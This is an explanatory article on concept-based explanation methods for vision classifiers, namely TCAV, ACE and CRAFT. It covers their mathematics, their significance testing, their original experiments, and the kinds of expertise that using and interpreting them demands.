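# Explaining vision models by concepts with TCAV, ACE and CRAFT, and the expertise this requires

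## What these methods explain, and for whom

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "zebra", "police van" or a grade of eye disease. Most classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on many labelled pictures instead of writing rules by hand. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network returns the right labels. The finished network may be very accurate, but nobody can tell the reasons for its answers by reading those numbers. The field of explainable AI, or xAI, tries to recover those reasons.

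Concept-based explanation is a branch of xAI that describes a classifier through concepts, which are visual properties that people can recognise and name, such as a texture, a colour, a part or an object. No formula defines "striped", so the methods represent a concept by a set of example images or pieces of images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), and Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization for Explainability) in *CRAFT* (2022). All three methods work on a trained network and leave it unchanged. They are old by the standards of the field, but researchers still build on them. For example, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts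 used by large multimodal models* (2026) applies TCAV's calculation to models that handle images and text together.

### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier receives a photograph of a zebra as a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers for red, green and blue. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer uses arithmetic to turn the list of numbers from the layer before into a new list. The list a chosen layer produces for the photograph is called the photograph's activation at that layer. A layer with 2,000 measurements at each of 8 × 8 positions in the picture produces 128,000 numbers, which TCAV treats as a single list.

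That list can be treated as coordinates. Each image is then a point in a space with 128,000 dimensions (the layer's activation space), and "more striped" can be a direction in it. The coordinates capture different things at different depths. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from activations alone. The classifiers did well on colours at every layer, but did better on people and objects in the later layers.

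The final layer produces one number per class, called the class score or logit. ImageNet, the photograph collection on which researchers most often test these methods, has 1,000 classes, so a network for ImageNet produces 1,000 logits for the zebra photograph. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

That leaves the gradient. Suppose the zebra logit stands at 9.0. Raise one of the numbers that feed into it by a tiny amount, run the arithmetic again, and the logit may come out at 9.0002, or at 8.9999. The change in the logit divided by the size of the nudge is a slope, and the gradient is the complete list of such slopes, one for every number that could be nudged. (Software gets the whole list in one backward pass through the network, without trying the nudges one at a time.)

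A developer can take the gradient with respect to the pixels, or with respect to the activation at some layer in between. Fel and colleagues write the network as two parts joined together,

$$f(x) = h(g(x)),$$

where $g$ carries the image $x$ to its activation and $h$ carries the activation on to the output. The older style of explanation goes back through both parts to the pixels. TCAV stops at the join and measures how $h$ responds when the activation moves in a concept's direction. ACE and CRAFT look for their concepts at the join too. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) gives the common recipe in two steps: infer how the network encodes a concept, typically as a vector in activation space, then determine the concept's effect on the output.

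### One picture or a whole class

Saliency maps, the older style of explanation, are heatmaps of the pixels that most affected a prediction. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes the original form as the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Saliency maps are easy to produce for an existing network and easy to look at. They are local explanations, each covering a single prediction on a single image.

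A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered, but not what about that part mattered. The same survey gives the example of a bright patch on a bird's head, which could mean "beak" or "bright area". Fel and colleagues describe a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard network labels "shovel". The ordinary heatmap highlights part of the picture but doesn't show why anything there should suggest a shovel. CRAFT's output for the same picture points to two concepts, which its designers read as "dirt", common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear while they clear snow from a driveway. These concepts make the mistake understandable, but CRAFT supplied only a group of image crops for "ski pants", and people chose the name by looking at them.

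Heatmaps also explain only one image at a time, so they do not show how important a feature is to a whole class. Kim and colleagues give the hypothetical example of saliency maps for two cat photographs, where the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. To judge from such maps how important ears are to the class "cat", a person has to go through many pictures and form an impression.

They also tested how accurate such impressions are. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, so that a network could learn from the object, the caption or both. They then ran the networks on pictures without captions to find out which of the two each network had relied on. Finally, they showed saliency maps to 50 online workers and asked them to rate how much the object and the caption mattered. The workers rated the right one higher 52%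 of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is a small study of two kinds of map, run by the inventors of TCAV, a rival method, and the workers never saw TCAV's output. It is evidence against reading saliency maps by eye, but it does not show whether the same people would have read TCAV scores any better. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the difficulty of linking the important pixels in a heatmap to meaningful concepts, and it again represents concepts as directions in activation space.

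A dataset-level explanation, which many papers call a global explanation, describes how the network treats a whole class or dataset. One example is "the zebra class depends on stripes". In TCAV, this means that for a large share of zebra images, the zebra score would rise if the image's activation moved slightly in the direction of "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this is true.

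Such explanations can be surprising. Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on an ImageNet network and found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They then checked 50 of the training images and found jerseys in 48. The network had learned this pattern from the photographs, so it might well misclassify a photograph of a ball on an empty court.

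This is why a developer looking for a systematic fault wants a statement about the whole class. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays, not knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Her accuracy figures will look fine as long as the test images carry the same tags. A saliency map can't reveal the problem if the X-ray has no tag. If she finds a map that does highlight a tag, she still has to work out whether the network relies on tags across the class or only in that image. She needs to know that the arthritis class as a whole depends on the tag.

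A class-wide statement loses detail about individual images. If a concept's TCAV score is 0.8, the concept does not raise the class score for one image in five, and the TCAV score does not identify those images. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) warn in *ConceptExplainer* that a global explanation summarises local behaviour and can mislead on its own. Their software therefore shows both global and local explanations.

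### What each method is for

TCAV suits someone who already suspects that a model relies on a particular concept. The user collects pictures of the concept (30 from an image search were enough in some of Kim and colleagues' experiments) and gets a number for the class in question. Kim and colleagues' tests confirmed some unsurprising dependencies, such as red for fire engines, and some unwelcome ones, such as a "female" concept for the class "apron". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the freedom to test any concept one can illustrate as an advantage of TCAV, and the work of assembling the pictures as a disadvantage.

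TCAV tests only the concepts people choose, so it cannot reveal a network's reliance on a concept they did not think to test. Ghorbani and colleagues raised this objection when they proposed ACE, arguing that the range of possible concepts is unlimited and people may pick the wrong ones. The arthritis engineer faces this problem. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV revealed a network's reliance on a visible tag when the researchers tested for the tag, but not when they tested only other concepts.

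ACE is for users who have no list of candidate concepts to test. It takes a set of images from one class, cuts them into segments, groups similar segments and ranks the groups by their importance to the class. For police vans, the top groups included tyres and the police logo. Its inventors call the method Automated Concept-based Explanation, but *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) calls the same method Automatic Concept Extraction.

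CRAFT also lists the concepts of a class, and it shows where each one appears in a single image. For the class "chain saw", it returned groups that its designers interpreted as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. It gave each group an importance for the class and a separate heatmap on any given photograph. A developer who learns that the class depends partly on jeans can then find the particular picture in which jeans changed the model's prediction.

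*FACE* (2025), which proposes a newer method in CRAFT's line, describes the step from TCAV to ACE and CRAFT as automation, because the later methods need no hand-labelled concept images. Only the collecting is automated. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that the groups that ACE and CRAFT find have no names and may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, so someone still has to look at them and decide what they are. Much of the human judgement that TCAV requires at the start therefore comes at the end with ACE and CRAFT.

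### Whose expertise?

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to ranking people on a single scale from novice to expert. They separate the kind of knowledge a person has (theory from textbooks, practice with tools, personal experience) from its subject (machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting). A radiologist and a machine-learning engineer are both experts, but each may lack the other's knowledge, so calling these methods "for experts" leaves unclear who can use them.

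Three kinds of knowledge matter most for concept-based explanation. Model engineering is the ability to build, train and run networks, including extracting activations and gradients from a chosen layer. xAI expertise is knowledge of how explanation methods work and fail. Subject knowledge is an understanding of what the pictures show.

Skill in building models does not guarantee skill in reading explanations of them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists each use one of two popular explanation tools on a dataset and model with six common problems to uncover. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six, yet rated their confidence in understanding the tool's charts at 5.6 out of 7. In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The tools were designed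 for tabular data, not images, so the numbers do not transfer to TCAV.

Kim and colleagues needed medical knowledge to interpret TCAV scores for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the scores were high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The aneurysm was labelled with an abbreviation unfamiliar to people without medical training, but the doctor they consulted recognised the high score as a mistake. It was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate, and she said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight. The hospital tag is an easier case, since almost anyone can see that a tag is not a symptom, but Adebayo and colleagues hold that judging a signal to be spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

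These distinctions make it easier to judge a disagreement in the literature about how much expertise explanation tools require. Kim and colleagues listed accessibility first among their goals for TCAV, defining it as "Requires little to no ML expertise of user". Eight years later, *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) listed several explanation tools, including TCAV, and said that many of them "still require expert interpretation", which makes them hard to fit into development workflows.

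Neither statement is a measured result. The 2017 statement is a design goal, and the paper contains no trial in which people without machine-learning training run TCAV. The 2025 statement is half a sentence in a section on related work, with no study behind it and no citation for the point about expertise. It also groups TCAV with tools that highlight regions of an image, which TCAV does not do. Where Nguyen and colleagues discuss TCAV by itself, they instead object that its results depend on the concepts the user supplies and that a complete set is hard to gather.

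The two statements may not conflict. "ML expertise" most naturally means model engineering, while "expert interpretation" could mean xAI expertise, subject knowledge or both. A doctor who has never trained a network might choose good example pictures and understand the score's medical meaning, but still not know whether the score was due to chance. Huang and colleagues come close to holding both views, writing that concept-based explanations require minimal prior knowledge about neural networks, but also that non-experts struggle to navigate the many concepts that automatic methods produce.

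The further claim that these methods stay out of ordinary development because they require expertise needs its own evidence, since other causes could produce the same result. Huang and colleagues noted in 2022 that concept methods were not widely used, and guessed that one reason was that people normally had to create the concepts by hand. Creating them also takes an expert's time.

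## Running TCAV to test a concept you suspect

To run TCAV, a user needs a trained network, a class and a concept they suspect influences the network's predictions of that class. The usual example is an ImageNet network, the class "zebra" and the concept "striped".

### From two folders of pictures to a direction

The user starts by filling two folders with pictures. One holds examples of the concept, such as striped fabric, wallpaper and fish. The other holds random pictures that represent everything else. The concept pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its classes. In *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, Li uses 50 pictures per folder and advises readers to use more. Captum, a library that runs TCAV on PyTorch models, has a tutorial, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet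 model*, that uses 120.

More pictures won't help if they all share something besides the concept. LIT's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a guide to Google's software for inspecting models, gives the example of "stripes" pictures that are all of T-shirts. The direction they produce mixes "striped" with "T-shirt", and the later calculations can't separate the two. The guide's remedy is to use plain T-shirts as the contrasting pictures, so that stripes are the main difference between the folders.

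Next the user picks a layer and runs both folders through the network as far as that layer. Each picture comes out as an activation $a$. The user then trains a linear classifier to tell the two folders apart from the activations alone. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$w \cdot a + b.$$

If the total is positive, the classifier answers "striped", and if it is negative, "not striped". The activations for which the total is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two sides. The list of weights $w$, read as an arrow, stands at right angles to that boundary and points towards the striped side. In geometry this arrow is the boundary's normal. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector, or CAV:

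$$v_C = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Several kinds of linear classifier work, and logistic regression is a common choice. You can also skip the training and subtract the average random activation from the average concept activation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this second method to anyone who needs a stable direction. They cite a measurement showing that it is about 46 times faster than logistic regression, and they found that the different methods produce very similar directions.

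Training produces a CAV whatever pictures the user supplies. With 128,000 numbers per picture and only 100 pictures, a linear classifier can almost always split the two folders perfectly, even if both hold random pictures. The user therefore has to test the classifier on pictures it has not seen. Kim and colleagues kept back a test set a third the size of the training set. Good accuracy on held-out pictures means that the layer carries information that distinguishes the folders, but the zebra score may not depend on that information, and the information may be "T-shirtness" rather than "stripedness".

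Kim and colleagues checked what a CAV represented in two ways. First, they sorted new pictures by how closely their activations aligned with the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted neckties by a "model women" concept, the top three showed women wearing neckties. Second, they altered a random image step by step until its activation pointed strongly along the CAV, which for "knitted texture" produced a recognisably knitted pattern. Both checks rely on a person judging whether the pictures look right.

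### From the direction to a score

The CAV says what "more striped" means at the chosen layer. The remaining question is whether the zebra logit rises in that direction. As before, $g(x)$ is the activation of image $x$. Write $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns an activation into the logit of class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ at image $x$ is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(g(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(g(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(g(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

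The middle expression is a directional derivative, a slope like those in the gradient except that the tiny nudge $\epsilon$ runs along the CAV. The expression on the right gives the same number without any nudging. Software computes the gradient of the logit at the image's activation, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the CAV and adds up the products.

The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity:

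$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of images labeled $k$, and the vertical bars give the number of images in a set. A zebra photograph that the network misclassifies as a horse still belongs to the zebra set, because its label is "zebra".

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, the CAV for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and the user has five zebra photographs.

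| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 | no |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | yes |
| 5 | (0, −1) | −0.6 | no |

Three of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6.

If every gradient were a hundred times smaller, the sensitivities would be 0.022, 0.002, −0.002, 0.007 and −0.006. The zebra logit would hardly respond to stripes, but the score would still be 0.6, because TCAV counts the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their sizes. For the same reason, photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 1, although its sensitivity is eleven times smaller. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that includes size, and the Captum software reports one next to the share of positive signs. In Captum's zebra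 example, the share at one layer was 1.0 with either of two random folders, while the size measure was 2.2 with one folder and 1.1 with the other. The sizes thus add information, but they also depend more on which random pictures the user drew.

A coding mistake can also reverse the sign. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient of activation arrays*, a programmer quotes the function from the original TCAV code that takes the sign. The function counts a negative product as a positive influence because, according to a comment in the code, its gradient points towards a *lower* class probability. Anyone who copies that rule but uses an ordinary logit gradient will get 0.4 in the example above, and may not notice the error because 0.4 is a plausible score.

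The choice of layer also affects the score. Closer to the output, less arithmetic remains after the layer, and that arithmetic is more nearly linear. If it were perfectly linear, the gradient would be the same for every image. For example, if all five photographs had the gradient (2, 1), all five sensitivities would be 2.2 and the score would be 1. A concept direction that pointed even slightly against that gradient would score 0, and no score between 0 and 1 would be possible. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, saw their own variant of the score move steadily towards its extremes as they approached the output, and gave this explanation.

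LIT's guide nevertheless recommends the layer closest to the prediction. One reason to do so is that a concept that matters late in the network influences the answer more directly. But a score of 1.0 from the last layer is weak evidence that the model relies strongly on the concept, because random directions there also tend to score close to 0 or 1. Pfau and colleagues advise testing several layers and checking that the concept pushes the class score in the same direction at each one, which seems safer.

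They also question the tiny nudge, because real changes to an image are larger and the slope at one point may not show what happens a step away. To test this, they trained a network on microscope images of lymph nodes, with the contrast raised in the cancerous ones so that the network could learn to use contrast as a clue. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how much each prediction moved. Using TCAV's sensitivities to tell which of two images had the larger change in prediction gave the right answer 45% of the time at an early layer and about 70% at three later ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their alternative, RCAV, moves the activation a real distance along the CAV and runs the rest of the network again. It was right 83% to 92% of the time. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for whole classes, so this doesn't test the TCAV score itself, but it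 is a good reason not to rank individual photographs by the numbers in the sensitivity column.

### Comparing one concept with another

In relative TCAV, the user fills the classifier's second folder with pictures of a rival concept instead of random pictures. The CAV then points from "dotted" to "striped", for example. With more than two candidates, the user can put all the others in the second folder together, such as dotted and meshed textures when the concept being tested is "striped".

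Kim and colleagues proposed relative CAVs for concepts that resemble each other. The ordinary CAVs for brown hair and black hair, for example, point in similar directions, so both will score high for any class that depends on hair. A relative CAV cancels the shared part. LIT's guide applies the method to text, using film reviews that contain the word "actor" as one folder and copies with "actress" instead as the other. The result was not statistically significant, so the test gave no evidence that the swap affected whether the classifier judged a review positive.

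A relative score, however, shows only how one concept compares with another. If the CAV is computed by subtracting averages, the relative direction, before scaling, is exactly the ordinary "striped" direction minus the ordinary "zigzagged" direction, and the sensitivities subtract in the same way. If stripes would raise an image's zebra logit at a rate of 0.5 and zigzags at a rate of 0.7, the relative sensitivity is −0.2, so the image counts against stripes even though stripes would raise its zebra logit. A low relative score can therefore mean that the class depends more on the rival concept, and a user who wants to know whether stripes matter at all should use random pictures for comparison.

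The best-known TCAV results, Kim and colleagues' scores for fire engines, aprons and dumbbells, are relative, so they rank the concepts in each comparison against each other.

### Testing whether the score is due to chance

Any two folders yield a CAV and therefore a score. Another draw of random pictures gives a slightly different CAV and perhaps a different score. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may see 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept pictures and a fresh batch of random pictures each time. They reasoned that a direction unrelated to the class should score around 0.5 on average, so they tested whether the average score differed from 0.5.

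The tool for this is a t-test. It divides the distance between the average score and 0.5 by the uncertainty of the average:

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average TCAV score, $s$ the standard deviation of the scores across runs and $n$ the number of runs. The further $t$ lies from zero, the harder it is to put the result down to chance. The usual standard is a p-value below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce so large a $t$ less than one time in twenty.

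When someone tests many concepts, a few will pass by chance, so Kim and colleagues added a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. They divided by two, but Li's chapter says to divide by the number of concepts. A strict user would also count layers, so three concepts at nine layers would make 27 tests and lower the threshold to about 0.002.

The outcome depends heavily on $n$. Suppose the scores average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 10 runs,

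$$t = \frac{0.12}{0.25 / \sqrt{10}} \approx 1.5,$$

which falls short of the 2.3 needed with so few runs. With 500 runs and the same average and spread, $t$ is about 10.7, far beyond the 2.0 needed. Twenty runs would have been just enough. The concept matters no more to the network in one case than in the other. With 500 runs, even an average of 0.53 would pass after Kim and colleagues' correction. "Significant" here means that the average is reliably different from 0.5, and it may be different by very little.

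Few users run TCAV 500 times. Li uses 10 random folders, calls 10 the recommended minimum and leaves out the Bonferroni correction in the worked example. Captum's tutorial uses four, and the sample command on Kim and colleagues' page for their own software package uses two. A concept may fail such a short test only because it had too few runs.

The released code also runs a different test from the one in the paper. The function that draws the results chart, `plot_results()`, compares the concept's scores with those of random concepts, meaning CAVs trained with random pictures in both folders, rather than with 0.5. It uses a significance cut-off of 0.05, with no correction for multiple tests. If a concept fails, the function draws its bar at 0.01 with an asterisk, which a newcomer could easily mistake for a very low score.

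Comparing with random concepts makes sense because their average score may not be 0.5. If most directions at a layer raise the zebra logit, random concepts will also score above 0.5, and a real concept should have to score higher than they do. The table shows how much the choice of comparison matters for one set of concept scores with an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.25. It assumes that the comparison group has the same number of scores and the same standard deviation.

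| Concept scores compared with | t with 10 runs | t with 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| the fixed value 0.5 | 1.5 | 10.7 |
| random concepts that average 0.50 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| random concepts that average 0.60 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| their own mirror image, which averages 0.38 | 2.1 | 15.2 |

The last row shows the test used in Captum's tutorial, which trains one classifier on "striped" against "random" and then compares that classifier's scores for the two. Because the two directions are exact opposites, the scores add up to 1. In the tutorial's printed results they are 1.0 and 0.0, or 0.98 and 0.02. Using the two scores as separate evidence makes $t$ about 40% larger than in the test against 0.5. In the example, the concept therefore just passes with 10 runs, although it fails every other test in that column.

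Pfau and colleagues tried the t-test on cases where it ought to fail. They chose concepts and classes that seem to have nothing to do with each other, textures for the great white shark and colours for the apron, and tested them at several layers of an ImageNet network. TCAV's t-test called every one of the results significant. Nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, as they acknowledge, but a test that never says no is not much of a filter. (Kim and colleagues did report one success for theirs: it threw out a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.)

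Part of the problem is probably that only the random pictures change between runs, while the concept folder stays the same. Even if the folder contains 50 arbitrary photographs, the 500 CAVs will resemble each other, because they all point towards those same photographs. If that direction happens to score 0.6, it will score about 0.6 in every run, and the result will pass the t-test. Extra runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from the random pictures, but not the uncertainty that comes from which photographs are in the concept folder.

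Pfau and colleagues' replacement is a permutation test. It shuffles the labels on the pictures so that each folder becomes a mixture, trains a CAV on the shuffled folders and computes the score. It does this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as far from neutral as the real score. On the shark textures, this cut TCAV's false alarm rate from 100% to 60%. When the test was combined with RCAV's real step along the CAV, the rate fell to 13%, and to zero after correction for multiple tests. The permutation test is clearly the better of the two, but it was still far from enough for plain TCAV.

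Researchers also disagree about how best to use a limited supply of random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the CAV becomes more stable as the number of random pictures grows, with ten times as many pictures giving a tenth of the variance. The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way, because some images have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips its sign, and each flip changes the count by a whole image. Averaging the scores from many runs does help, so they advise splitting the pictures into many modest batches, one for each run.

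Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, blame the same sign-counting but draw the opposite conclusion. They put all the pictures into a single CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of class images, and $\tau_i$ is how much image $i$'s sensitivity would typically vary between draws of pictures. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. An image with zero sensitivity counts as 0.5, one with a sensitivity equal to its noise counts as 0.84, and one at twice its noise counts as 0.98. If the noise is normally distributed, a flatter version of the curve reproduces the average of the many-run score with about a third less variance.

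Wenkmann and Garreau's advice still holds for the ordinary score, because counting signs makes the many runs necessary. The graded score measures how sure one can be of the sign, but it does not restore the sizes that TCAV discards. If every gradient shrinks a hundredfold, so does every $\tau_i$, and the result stays the same.

### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on two well-known ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. For the class "dumbbell", they collected 30 pictures of each candidate concept from an image search, and "arms" scored as the most important. An earlier project had generated pictures of what a network associates with dumbbells, and these showed an arm holding the weight. TCAV measured an association that people had previously only seen in pictures. The agreement is encouraging, but Kim and colleagues knew what answer to expect.

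The experiment with captions written into the pictures was a harder test, because Kim and colleagues had some idea of the correct answer. They trained four networks, each on a dataset with a different rate of wrong captions. At a rate of 30%, nearly a third of the cab pictures would have some other word, such as "rabbit", as their caption. The more often the captions were wrong, the less a network could gain from using them. Kim and colleagues then made one CAV from pictures of the object and another from captions on a background of shuffled pixels. They compared the TCAV scores with each network's accuracy on pictures without captions.

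All four networks classified cabs well without captions, and the object concept scored high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the rate of wrong captions, and so did the TCAV score for the object. This is the paper's best evidence that TCAV tracks what a network relies on, but it covers only four small networks and two reported classes. The ground truth is also approximate, because a network that classifies cabs correctly without captions might still use the caption when there is one.

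Kim and colleagues compared TCAV's correct ranking of object and caption with the answers of 50 online workers, who were right 52% of the time using saliency maps from two of these networks. But the workers were lay people reading heatmaps, while TCAV's inventors read their own numbers. A fair test would have given a second group of workers the TCAV bar charts and asked them the same questions.

The study of diabetic eye disease had no ground truth for checking TCAV's scores, so Kim and colleagues asked a specialist. For grade 4, the most severe, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for and a low score to a sign that is irrelevant at that grade. For grade 1, the correct sign also scored high, but so did the aneurysms, which the specialist recognised as a mistake. However, only one doctor assessed the results, for a single model, and Kim and colleagues don't report retraining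 the network to see whether the mistake went away.

The TCAV paper ends with a small experiment on deceiving a network. The researchers added carefully computed changes that made the network label an image of near-random noise "zebra" with 100% confidence. The scores for "striped" on such images were distributed differently from those on real zebras. The researchers suggested that an unusual pattern of concept scores might one day serve as an alarm, but they did not call it a defence.

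### What the user had to decide

Suppose the eye specialist wanted to run the test herself. She would be the best person to choose the concept and the pictures, because she knows which signs matter for which grade and would notice if all her aneurysm pictures also showed bleeding. An engineer couldn't supply this subject knowledge.

Extracting activations and gradients from the network takes model engineering. She would have to find the layer by its name in the code and prepare the pictures exactly as the network's designers did. Ready-made software shortens the work, but each package requires a particular framework, TensorFlow for Kim and colleagues' package and PyTorch for Captum.

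Most of the remaining decisions call for xAI expertise. She would have to choose between random pictures and a rival sign for the second folder, pick a layer, and know why scores run to extremes near the output. She would also have to decide how many runs to do, what to compare the scores with, and how many tests to correct for. A bad choice still produces a normal-looking score between 0 and 1, with no error message, and neither her medical training nor an engineer's skill in building networks would be enough to spot the mistake. Directions can also shift with the choice of concept pictures and layer, so she would need to run further checks.

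Software can make these decisions for her by default or leave them out. In PyTorch Concepts, a newer library, the function *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* returns only the score. Its documentation describes the significance test as part of the experiment protocol and points to a separate example.

Li concludes that TCAV does not require machine-learning expertise, because users only have to collect pictures. In the same chapter, Li tells them to check that their scores are normally distributed with equal variances before they trust the t-test, and to use a different kind of test if they are not. Li may well be right about collecting the pictures, but users need to have studied statistics to follow that last instruction.

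## Running ACE to list the concepts of a class

With TCAV, the user has to think of each concept to test and supply a folder of example pictures for it. ACE finds the concepts automatically in photographs of the class and returns a ranked list. Each concept on the list is a group of image pieces with a TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted every concept on that list to have three properties. The first is meaningfulness, which means that an example makes sense on its own and different people give it a similar meaning. A patch of stripes is meaningful in this sense, unlike a single pixel. The second is coherency, which means that examples of a concept look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts. The third is importance, which they define as the concept being necessary for a correct prediction.

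ACE cuts the photographs into segments to get meaningful pieces, groups similar segments to get coherent concepts, and scores the groups with TCAV to find the important ones. A patient person could do the cutting and grouping by hand, and most of ACE's faults come from doing these two steps less well than that person would.

### From a folder of photographs to a ranked list

Ghorbani and colleagues used 50 training photographs per class. They ran SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, three times on each photograph to get 15, 50 and 80 segments. They used three sizes because small segments tend to contain textures and colours, while larger ones contain parts and whole objects. This gave 145 segments per photograph, or about 7,250 per class. SLIC does not detect objects, so a segment can contain half a wheel and some road. Neural networks that segment by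 object follow object boundaries more closely, but at the time they were slower and most could not work at several sizes.

The classifier accepts only images of a fixed size, and segments have irregular outlines. ACE therefore fills the area around each segment with grey and stretches the result to the required size without keeping its proportions. It then runs each segment through the network and records the activation at one layer. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of an Inception-V3 network. Earlier layers were better for comparing colours and textures, and later ones for objects. The researchers chose a late layer, mixed_8, as the best compromise.

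ACE treats two segments as similar if their activations are close together in the layer's activation space. To group them it uses k-means clustering, with 25 clusters. The algorithm starts with 25 provisional centres, assigns every segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats until the groups settle. It is looking for the centres $c_1, \dots, c_{25}$ that make this total small:

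$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert a_i - c_j \rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of segment $i$ and the double bars give the ordinary straight-line distance.

Next comes a clean-up. In each cluster, ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre and discards the others as outliers. It also discards whole clusters that are too rare. With 50 photographs, a cluster survives if it meets any one of these conditions:

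- its segments come from more than 25 photographs;
- its segments come from more than 12 photographs, and there are more than 50 of them;
- it has more than 100 segments.

(The sizes must refer to the cluster before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 segments.) In the police van class, ACE keeps the asphalt cluster because asphalt appears in almost every photograph, and discards grass that appears in only one.

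Each surviving cluster then replaces the concept folder in TCAV. This step distinguishes the word "Police" on the side of the van, which is important to the police van score, from asphalt, which is common but unimportant.

The user still has to supply random pictures for TCAV. The instructions for *ACE*, the method's TensorFlow code, recommend more than 20 folders of them, and the sample command uses 40. These folders hold whole photographs, while the concept folder holds stretched segments, many surrounded by grey. The resulting direction may therefore partly represent "piece of a picture on grey", the same problem as with the striped T-shirts. Comparing the clusters' scores should be safer than interpreting a single score, because the grey affects every cluster.

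### Do the top concepts matter to the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues separately tested whether the network needs the concepts, because a high TCAV score doesn't show this. They took 1,000 validation images from the 100 ImageNet classes on which they had run ACE, cut them into segments and assigned each segment to the most similar concept. Then they added or removed concepts one at a time, starting with the highest TCAV score, and recorded the network's accuracy.

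The top five concepts alone brought accuracy to within 80% of the original, which presumably means at least four-fifths of it. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. The experiment also included adding and removing concepts in random and reverse order. This comparison matters because an image with large holes is unlike anything in the training set, so a network may misclassify it whichever concepts are missing.

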